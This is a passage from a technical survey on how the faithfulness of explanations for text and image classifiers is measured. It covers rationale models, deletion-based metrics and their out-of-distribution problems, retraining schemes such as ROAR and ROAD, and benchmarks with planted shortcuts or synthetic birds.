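The four researchers from the two sides later wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) together. It builds on a design that Tao Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, now usually called select-then-predict. An extractor first selects the tokens that serve as the explanation, and a separate predictor then sees only those tokens, so the rest of the text cannot affect the prediction directly.

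Lei's version trains the two networks together. The extractor gives each token a probability of being kept, and a random draw with that probability decides whether to keep it. Training penalises wrong predictions and rationales that are long or scattered. Because a random draw has no gradient, the extractor has to learn by trial and error, which makes training unstable. The 2020 design, called FRESH, avoids this. It marks rationales using attribution scores from an ordinary classifier, then trains a new predictor on those rationales alone.

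DeYoung and colleagues treated select-then-predict models as faithful by construction and reported only how well the text they selected matched the text people marked. The best token F1 was 0.81 on FEVER, where people scored 0.87, and 0.13 on BoolQ, where people scored 0.62. On Movie Reviews, Lei's model, when trained without human marks, had a token F1 of 0.32 but an overlap F1 of 0.01, probably because it picked scattered words that rarely covered half of a marked phrase.

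*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows why a rationale that is "faithful by construction" can still fail to explain a classification. The extractor could contain any opaque classifier that reads the whole review. It could then pass on the first word if it decides the review is positive and the first two if it decides the review is negative, so that the predictor only has to count the words. The predictor uses nothing but the rationale, yet "The film" doesn't explain why the review is negative. A subtler extractor could decide that the review is negative and then pass on three negative words, which would look convincing to a human reader.

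They also tested two real models on short film reviews, replacing single words with near-synonyms such as "story" and "narrative". Even when the prediction stayed the same, the rationale changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. For the first model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who had seen ten examples of a model's choices then tried to match rationales to sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have got by guessing.

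A related failure can arise without any hidden classifier. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained an extractor to pick a random 10% of each beer review and a predictor to classify the result. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same snippets, so they contained little real evidence. The predictor had learned accidental patterns in what the extractor chose. In one example from a standard model, the whole rationale for a positive review was a full stop.

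A select-then-predict rationale is therefore faithful to the predictor, but the extractor may have made most of the decision, and how it chose the rationale remains unknown. Jacovi and Goldberg called such cases "Trojan explanations". According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), they suggested reversing the order, so that the model first classifies the full text and then builds up a rationale until it is enough to produce the same prediction. Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection first and require an extractor that people can understand.

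### Human marks as a standard for the model

DeYoung and colleagues accept that agreement with human marks doesn't establish faithfulness. Carton and colleagues measured how much the two can differ by treating the human marks as if they were a model's explanation. They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER.

The words that annotators marked often scored poorly. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another. The marked words alone were enough for the classifier, but removing them lowered its probability by only 0.001 because the second insult was still there. In other cases, the classifier caused the low score. In one, it had to compare "a man sits" with "the man is laying down", and the annotator marked only "sits" and "laying". The classifier hadn't learned that this contrast was enough, so a sensible rationale failed the sufficiency test.

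The human-marked rationales didn't score better with more accurate classifiers. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, than for logistic regression or a random forest. A low score can therefore come from the rationale, the model, or how the metric works on that model.

### Making scores comparable between models

Some classifiers favour one class even when given no text. Carton and colleagues' classifier predicts "no attack" for the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one." and also for an empty text. An empty rationale for this comment therefore appears almost perfectly sufficient, although its comprehensiveness is zero.

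They correct for this with the null difference, the fall in probability when the whole text disappears:

null difference = p(full text) − p(empty text)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

For the film review, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so a comprehensiveness of 0.60 is normalised to 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. A second classifier might also give the full review 0.90 but give an empty text 0.80. If removing the rationale lowers its output to 0.80, the raw comprehensiveness is only 0.10, but this equals the null difference, so the normalised score is 1. The raw scores would suggest that the explanation is six times better for the first classifier.

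The correction for sufficiency follows the same idea. When Carton and colleagues applied it, they found that the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

Dividing by the null difference doesn't remove every difference between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 with all inputs present and 0 with all of them removed. If features are removed from most to least important according to the correct attributions, the first model's output falls by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature. The null difference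 is 1 for both models, so dividing by it doesn't change either score.

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal could give for that model and that text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then score 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible average score was about 0.3 for one real classifier and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly the best possible for the first but mediocre for the second.

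Normalising often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On the AG News dataset of news articles, the rank correlation between the raw and normalised orderings of models was only 0.25 for comprehensiveness. The ordering of attribution methods within a model changed much less, with a correlation of 0.90. Raw scores are therefore usually adequate for choosing between LIME and gradients on one classifier, but not for claiming that one classifier is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had used raw scores to compare models.

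An exact answer requires trying every possible order of the tokens, which is feasible only for about 12 tokens. An approximate search took around ten minutes for a 512-token text on a fast graphics processor, and AG News needed a search 200 times as wide as most other datasets did.

Another approach is to divide an explanation's score by the score of random attribution, so that a result above 1 is better than chance. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) does this after normalising for the empty text. These scores need no human annotations, so they also work for languages without a rationale dataset.

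### Length and the random baseline

Longer rationales get better scores on both faithfulness measures. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises with the share of words removed, while sufficiency falls as the rationale grows. A rationale that consists of the whole review explains nothing, yet it has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness equal to the null difference.

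To compare single-word and phrase explanations fairly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* limits both to the same number of distinct tokens for each text. It gives a random baseline the same limit on average.

*ICE* (2026) shows that comprehensiveness can mislead without such a baseline. It compares comprehensiveness with a test of how often a rationale beats random tokens, across 120 combinations of model, task and metric in which language models explain their answers step by step. The two measures disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those, the rationale did better on comprehensiveness. Its score looked high, but removing random tokens had about as much effect as removing the rationale. *ICE* counted any comprehensiveness above 0.5 as a pass, which is slightly unfair to ERASER because DeYoung and colleagues set no pass mark and published random scores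 next to their results.

Part of the damage may also come from how unnatural the shortened texts are.

### Toolkits and later uses

DeYoung and colleagues called their leaderboard a "results board" and released the test data openly, partly because they didn't consider the choice of metrics settled. Their metrics have nevertheless become standard. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to introduce the evaluation of rationales, though it warns that the explanations that score best on another faithfulness metric may have the worst sufficiency.

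*ferret* (2022) is a Python library that makes this kind of test easy to run. It applies several attribution methods to a transformer classifier, scores the resulting explanations for faithfulness and plausibility, and provides datasets with human rationales.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from ferret's five attribution methods to eight. It kept ERASER's three agreement scores and two of its datasets, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, and added a collection of hateful and inoffensive social media posts. But it replaced the original faithfulness scores with "soft" versions, which blank out some of the numbers that represent a token instead of deleting the whole token. How many they blank out depends on the token's attribution score.

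In their trial on Movie Reviews, DeepLIFT, a method related to Integrated Gradients, had the best soft faithfulness scores, and SHAP's explanations agreed most with people's. As in 2019, the most plausible explanations and the most faithful ones came from different methods.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) also examines the two faithfulness scores for models that answer questions about pictures, with objects in place of words. In many cases with the best sufficiency scores, the model's answer changed even though the probability of its original answer fell by less than 0.01. A tiny drop can change the answer when two answers are almost tied, so it helps to report changed predictions as well as changed probabilities.

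*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) applies the scores to patient records, where the explanation cites tens of features per patient. Deleting them all at once, as ERASER does with a rationale, would leave hardly any record to test, so the main comprehensiveness score masks one cited feature at a time. This can miss the importance of features that back each other up, just as deleting only one of two insults can.

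## Does deleting words or pixels give a fair test?

Suppose we delete the words that an explanation scores highest in a film review, and the classifier's probability for "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The drop may occur because those words were evidence for "positive", but it may also occur because deleting them left a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input). Deletion, comprehensiveness and most other perturbation tests can't separate the two causes.

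*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of each photograph's pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the evidence needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

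In a table, a column's average is usually a believable replacement for a value, but covering a horse's head with a flat grey square produces an image unlike any ordinary photograph. Deleting "slow" and "superb" from "The film was slow but the ending was superb" leaves the ungrammatical "The film was but the ending was". Ghasemi Madani and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for text than for images, because a picture with a little noise is still recognisable, while changing one token can upset a prediction. This is plausible for small changes, but the fall to 0.5% shows that images are affected too when a test removes most of the picture.

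Tables have this problem too. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that sampling strongly correlated columns independently produces many improbable rows. Keeping the correlations reduced this problem, but sampling from bell curves still produced negative values in census columns that can't be negative.

### What exactly goes wrong

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual way of describing the problem. They say that, for one trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output. They object instead that the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on things it didn't learn from data, such as its random starting weights and training settings.

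Their example is a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the software replaces the word with a mask token, which stands for a missing word. The mask token never appears in the model's sentiment training, so that training doesn't determine the model's output for it. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.20 and the other 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then 0.75 in one run and 0.05 in the other, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

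### The replacement value can decide the winner

Hase and his co-authors compared five ways of removing random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, using accuracy to gauge how familiar the altered text was to the models. Substituting mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed positions worked best. On sentences from film reviews, deleting the words, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best option did, and replacing the words' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more.

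Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. This result is harder to interpret because a language model might fill the gap in "the film was ___" with "dull", which reads naturally but adds new evidence that could lower accuracy.

For images, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tested the same heat maps with three kinds of replacement value: zeros, values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, and values from an adversarial copy of the image, altered slightly to make the network fail. The scores below measure how quickly accuracy falls as features are replaced, starting with the highest-ranked. A score of 1 means accuracy falls at once to the level reached with every feature replaced. Each score is an average over three image collections and three networks.

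| Method | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.728 |
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

With zeros, Integrated Gradients comes first and Grad-CAM is level with random attribution. With interpolation, Grad-CAM comes first and is far ahead of random.

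The shape of the maps may explain part of this. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes some of the fall in the model's score during pixel-flipping tests to isolated pixels rather than lost information. Gradient maps are grainy, so deletion guided by them removes pixels scattered across the image, while deletion guided by Grad-CAM removes one compact area.

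It helps to compare removing the most relevant features first with removing the least relevant first. When zeros replaced the removed features, the gap between the two orders was 0.555 for Grad-CAM and 0.394 for Integrated Gradients, so Grad-CAM scored higher even with this crude replacement.

The choice of replacement still affects new results. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces an attribution method for a recent type of image network and tests it on 1,000 images. The method beat an older one on both versions of the network when removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, but not on both when they were blurred. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists two more choices that can affect the scores: the size of the removed pieces, and whether the test measures the probability of the predicted class or the correct one.

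### Retraining after removal

Hooker and her co-authors proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) so that damaged images would no longer be unfamiliar:

1. Train a network and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare this with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

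If a method finds the important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. On ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food images, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random at every level of removal from 10% to 90% of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed to beat random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Squaring a single map helped only slightly, so squaring alone doesn't explain the gain.

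Retraining takes a lot of computation. The study covered 18 methods, five levels, three collections, and both removing and keeping the top pixels. This made 540 altered datasets, and training five networks on each took 2,700 runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR on eight methods and had to leave out ImageNet, reporting results only for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images.

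ROAR can also give misleading results when evidence is redundant. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method ranks "great" first and "movie" second, masking both leaves "I really liked it", and a retrained classifier still gets the answer right. The ranking could still be faithful to the original classifier, which may have used only "great".

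The recursive version masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores on the masked text and then masks another tenth. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should pick out "liked". Even steps of a tenth are coarse. On hospital records about diabetes, using Integrated Gradients scores to mask ten tokens one at a time lowered RoBERTa's performance to 55%, while masking about 51 tokens in one step lowered it only to 65%.

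The researchers tested four attribution methods on eight datasets. Their summary score is 0% for a method no better than random and 100% for one that destroys performance at once. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored −14% for an LSTM and 57% for RoBERTa, where it was the best method. Attention, tested only on the LSTM, was among the best methods on every dataset except one of short film reviews, a better result than the earlier dispute over attention would suggest. But no method was best in every case, and they conclude that faithfulness has to be measured for each task and model.

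### Does retraining test the wrong model?

ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels, so it tests a different network from the one the heat maps explain. Hooker and her co-authors reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original network didn't use those pixels or other pixels carry the same information.

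The reply is convincing when accuracy drops, but the case where accuracy holds steady is a serious weakness. For the horse classifier that relied on a source tag, a faithful heat map highlights the tag. If ROAR removes the tag from every photograph and retrains, the new classifier can learn to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy may then barely change, and ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score.

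Their own artificial example has a similar difficulty. All 16 of its columns contain a shared disturbance η, but only four also carry the signal z that determines the label. When the 12 columns without the signal are removed first, accuracy falls quickly without retraining but holds with retraining until the informative columns start to be removed. Hooker and her co-authors take this as evidence for retraining, because ranking those 12 columns first is the worst possible ranking.

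It is the worst ranking for the data, but not necessarily for the model. If one column contains z + η and another contains only η, a linear model can subtract the second from the first to recover z. The model then relies on the second column, even though that column contains no information about the label. So retraining correctly measures the ground truth of the data but can be wrong about that of the model.

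Madsen and his co-authors accept a version of the objection, saying that recursive ROAR measures how faithful a method is for a model architecture, not for a particular trained model. That is useful for choosing a method, but someone who wants to know why a deployed classifier rejected an application needs a test of that classifier.

### What the gaps reveal

If a heat map highlights a horse exactly and the test paints the highlighted pixels grey, the picture contains a horse-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to classify such holes as "horse". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leakage through the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results. It may be one reason why gradient maps did worse than random in ROAR, since scattered random gaps have no outline that reveals the class.

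Text has its own form of leakage, in which the choice of masked words reveals the correct label. Benchmarks often explain the score of the correct class, because removing evidence for a wrong answer would improve performance. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and a method ranks it highly only in those reviews. Masking it there leaves "and" only in negative reviews. A retrained classifier can use this pattern, so accuracy may rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues saw a small rise like this on one artificial reading task. They argue that such leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

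Rong and her co-authors designed ROAD (remove and debias) to make the gaps harder to detect. It replaces the grey with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. In the version that Hsieh and his co-authors adapted for several types of data, the formula is

new value = (sum of 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12 + noise

If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, which reduces computation by up to 99%. It also ranks methods more consistently across different versions of the removal test.

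The drawback is that blending pixels from a brown coat produces more brown coat, so some of the evidence may survive. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry heat maps. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing the maps of the paper's own method raised their ROAR results to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

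A generative model can replace deleted pixels with more realistic content. Sarpong and Commey call this the principled solution, but note that someone must then check the generative model too. For example, it might fill a horse-shaped gap in a field with another horse.

### Making missing features normal

Developers can train the model on texts with gaps instead of disguising the gaps. Hase and his co-authors add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The model's output for a mostly masked text then depends on what it has learned from incomplete texts.

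This training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement values.

It also changed which method looked best. On SNLI, these were the sufficiency scores of LIME and Anchors, a method that searches for a few words that are enough to fix the prediction, in percentage points (lower is better):

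| Method | Ordinary training | Training with missing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |

Both scores got worse, and the order reversed. Hase and his co-authors argue that good scores are easier to get on an ordinary model, because broken inputs can push its confidence close to 0 or 1. Better explanation scores are therefore not a good reason to prefer ordinary training.

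*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same idea to run recursive ROAR without retraining. It fine-tunes a model once, on masked texts. The test then masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. A method passes if performance falls further than with random masking.

At each step, the test also checks statistically whether the masked text still resembles the model's training data. It might not, because training uses random masks, while masking guided by an attribution might hide every emotional word and leave the rest, a pattern that random masking rarely produces.

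### Adversarial Information Masking

Hsieh and his co-authors developed Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), which takes its replacement values from attacks on the network. An attack changes the whole image in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. Hsieh and his co-authors limited these changes so that accuracy on fully altered images falls to about chance. The test then copies altered values into the original image, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features.

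Random attribution should give the same curve in both directions. On images, the average gap between the two curves was 0.000 with AIM, −0.001 with zeros and 0.022 with interpolation, so AIM was no better than zeros. Its advantage over zeros was clearer on recordings of brain activity.

A second check measured the correlation between the rankings of attribution methods under the two orders of removal. AIM had the highest correlation in 30 of 48 settings, including five of the nine for images. But on ImageNet, interpolation had higher correlations than AIM on all three networks (0.76 to 0.82, against 0.49 to 0.61). Replacing pixels with zeros gave negative correlations on ImageNet, so methods that ranked high in one order tended to rank low in the other.

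AIM needs no retraining, but it requires an attack on every input. Hsieh and his co-authors haven't tested it on language models. AIM also replaces one kind of unfamiliar input with another, since ordinary training data contain no adversarial images. Attacks exploit the network's sensitivity to tiny changes, which is different from its reliance on what the picture shows.

### Two conditions for a fair test

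Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful attribution by two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a chosen tolerance. Validity means that the model's training prepared it for those changes. Most of the remedies above are attempts to achieve validity:

| Remedy | Did the tested model train on such inputs? | Is it the model that the scores explain? | Main cost |
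|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR and recursive ROAR | Yes | No | Retraining for every method and level |
| ROAD | No, but they look more natural | Yes | Some evidence may remain |
| Generative fills | No, but they look more natural | Yes | A second model to check |
| Training on masked inputs | Yes | Yes | A change to how the model is trained |
| AIM | No | Yes | An attack on every input |

Only training on masked inputs gets a yes in both columns. To use it on a model already trained in the ordinary way, someone would have to fine-tune the model and explain the new version instead. Steerling-8B, the eight-billion-parameter language model in the 2026 paper, is trained with masking from the start and learns by reconstructing masked tokens.

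Agreement is stricter than what most removal tests require, because those tests check only the order of the scores. Whether the scores agree also depends on which changes are tested. In the "not bad" example, the Shapley values of +0.4 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad" correctly predict that deleting both words lowers the output by 0.3. But deleting "not" alone lowers it by 0.9, from 0.3 to −0.6, while its score predicts a fall of only 0.4. This mismatch can occur even if the model handles missing words perfectly.

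### When the test resembles the method

LIME may have scored well on ERASER partly because both delete words. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, argue that a removal test can measure how closely a method resembles the test. They note that the M4 benchmark's developers acknowledged this problem for LIME.

Search methods resemble the metric most closely, because they use it to choose the explanation. Hase and colleagues tried random selections of tokens, scored each one with the evaluation metric and kept the best. With a budget of about 1,000 model runs per explanation, this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more careful search, which improves ten selections step by step, reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points on BoolQ, compared with 52.0 for LIME. They recommend this search for models trained with missing tokens, where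 they trust the metric. That is reasonable, but a good score on the metric used to choose an explanation isn't independent evidence that the explanation is good.

A useless explanation can also outscore real ones without any search. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a deliberately meaningless heat map called Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel a score of 1 except the top left one, which gets 0. They compared it with Grad-CAM and related methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

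Two common scores multiply the photograph by the heat map and run the network on the result. Average drop is the average percentage fall in the class score, counting rises as zero, and average increase is the share of photographs whose class score rises. Fake-CAM leaves the photograph almost untouched, so there is hardly anything to lower the score. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
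|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.8 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 13.3 | 54.2 |

Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks. Poppi and his co-authors write that it also had the best average increase on all six, but in their results Score-CAM did better on two. Deletion exposed Fake-CAM on every network, because the test removes pixels in the order a method ranks them and Fake-CAM's ranking isn't useful. Insertion was less reliable, since Fake-CAM beat three of the five real methods on VGG-16.

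Their replacement score combines average drop with how little of the image the map highlights and how similar the map remains when the method runs again on the highlighted image. The score is a harmonic mean, so a map scores close to zero if it does very badly on any one of these measures. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM gets 0.01 out of 100 and Score-CAM gets 78. But the score always rewards small maps, so a faithful map would lose points if the network recognised a forest from the whole picture.

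## Can text and images be built so that the right explanation is known?

In removal tests, researchers infer what a model used from how its output changes when the input is damaged. They can avoid that inference by building the data or the model so that the right explanation is known in advance. They can plant a feature that determines the label by itself, compose images from removable parts, or set a network's weights by hand.

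Researchers who design data so that the right explanation is known also need to check that the model uses the features they intended. In an example from *AttributionLab*, the labels depended on objects both in the centre and at the edges of a picture, but a network reached 100% training accuracy using only those at the edges.

### Planted words

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a film review on which four attribution methods disagree. The gradient gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier judges films by the people in them couldn't tell from these scores whether the review supports the suspicion.

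To see which methods find a known shortcut, they invented tokens that occur nowhere in the data, here called #0 and #1. They enlarged three datasets by 20% with copies of ordinary texts, put the tokens at random positions and let the tokens alone set the label. They used three rules:

- **Single token:** #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same rule applies, but only if a third special token is also present.
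- **Ordered pair:** #0 before #1 means class 0, and the reverse order means class 1.

They then tested two classifiers of the same design on texts that all contained a shortcut. The one trained on the enlarged data got at least 99.7% right, while the one trained on the original data got 50%. The rest of the text therefore didn't help with classification, so the first classifier must have used the planted tokens.

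The score is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The software looks at one token for the first rule and two for the others. These are the results for SST2, a dataset of short film reviews:

| Method and setting | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
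| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients from zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients from padding tokens | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient method is almost perfect if it combines each token's numbers with the L2 norm, but poor if it averages them. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. For the LSTM on ordered pairs, gradient times input is much better than the gradient alone.

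For BERT, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros scores the same as gradient times input on every dataset and rule. This may be because BERT first rescales each token's embedding to a standard size, so shrinking all the embeddings together towards zero barely changes what the later layers receive.

LIME's results also depend on which token it uses to replace words. On the token-in-context rule, its precision for BERT was 0.88 with the "unknown word" token and 0.62 with the mask token. Fine-tuning had exposed the classifier to the "unknown word" token but not the mask token, which is the problem Hase and his co-authors described. All these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

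The accuracy check is weaker for the two-token rules. A classifier that used only whichever of #0 and #1 came first would also label every ordered-pair test text correctly, and the check wouldn't detect this. The training data make this shortcut less likely because they include ordinary texts with just one of the tokens and an unrelated label. If a classifier did use the shortcut, a correct explanation would have a precision of 0.5. That seems unlikely for the LSTM here, since gradient times input usually ranked both tokens at the top.

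### Planted marks in photographs

A photograph with a planted watermark still contains the original evidence for its label. To remove that evidence, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, randomly reassigned the labels of photographs of easily confused birds, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They then altered part of every picture in the positive class by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue.

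Only the alteration now predicts the label, so a network that ignores it has an expected accuracy of 50% and practically no chance of getting 95% right on a test set of 200 photographs. Of 100 networks, 70 passed 95%, so nearly all of their attribution should fall in the altered region. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the picture, it put only 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random heat map.

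The methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. If a network classifies a picture as negative because the watermark is missing, a correct heat map highlights the corner where it would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count that corner as correct for both classes. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although users need the most help with faint ones.

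In a further experiment, the labels kept some connection with the birds. Suppose each photograph keeps its label with a probability of 0.8. A perfect classifier must still use the mark but may use the bird as well. We can treat the mark and the rest of the picture as two players and the accuracy as their winnings. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with the mark, and at most 0.8 with the bird alone. The Shapley value of the mark is at least

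((1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)) / 2 = 0.35

which is 70% of the 0.5 to be shared. Many heat maps fell outside such bounds, including SHAP's for most alterations. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because SHAP divides up one prediction and the bound concerns accuracy over a whole test set.

One study gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles could predict the label. An LSTM with attention reached 97% accuracy, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

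In another version, only the articles in the first half of a review indicated the label. All 11 training runs exceeded 97% accuracy, but these articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention (standard deviation 25.7 percentage points). An LSTM mixes information between words, so attention to a word next to an article may still draw on the article, but a reader who takes the weights as scores for the words themselves will be misled.

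### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) make an object matter more to one network than to another, without claiming to know how much it should score. Their benchmark, BAM, pastes objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the ten kinds of object appears in each of the ten kinds of scene. One network is trained to identify the object and another to identify the scene, using the same 100,000 pictures.

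They checked this by removing the object and the scene separately. Without the object, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's stayed at 95.5%. With the scene replaced by grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%, while the object network's stayed at 93.1%.

A good method should therefore give the dog a higher score when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network. If the dog's pixels average 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the model contrast score is 0.4. Grad-CAM had the largest contrast of the heat-map methods. Guided Backpropagation, which had also failed the weight randomisation test, outlined the dog almost regardless of how much the dog mattered to the network.

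The ranking of the methods depended on the measure. Plain gradients showed little contrast between networks, but they were among the best at giving a pasted object a lower score than the part of the scene it covered.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it barely changed the scene network's output. For over 80% of pictures, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the patch much more attribution than they had given the scene behind it. This may not always be an error, because positive and negative contributions within the patch can cancel out, and the test kept only the positive ones.

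Zhou and colleagues object that a network can always rely on the scene, even if a dog appears only in bamboo forests. The published checks partly address this. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy on those scenes from 97% to 78%, so the network did use the dog. When dogs appeared in every kind of scene, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. But 78% is still far above chance, so the network never relied on the dog alone. BAM can be used to check which of two scores should be higher, but it doesn't provide a correct value for either.

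### A bird with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure how much each part of a bird matters to a model's prediction. They used 3D software to draw 50 imaginary species, each with a fixed combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove the beak, the software redraws the scene without it, so there is no grey patch where the beak was.

A beakless bird could still be unfamiliar to the network, so half of the training pictures have random parts missing. The correct answer for such a picture includes every species that matches the remaining parts. The importance of a part is then

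g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

where f is the network's raw score for the species. Suppose the complete bird scores 10.0. The remaining figures might be:

| Part removed | Score without it | g | Heat map's total inside the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.35 |
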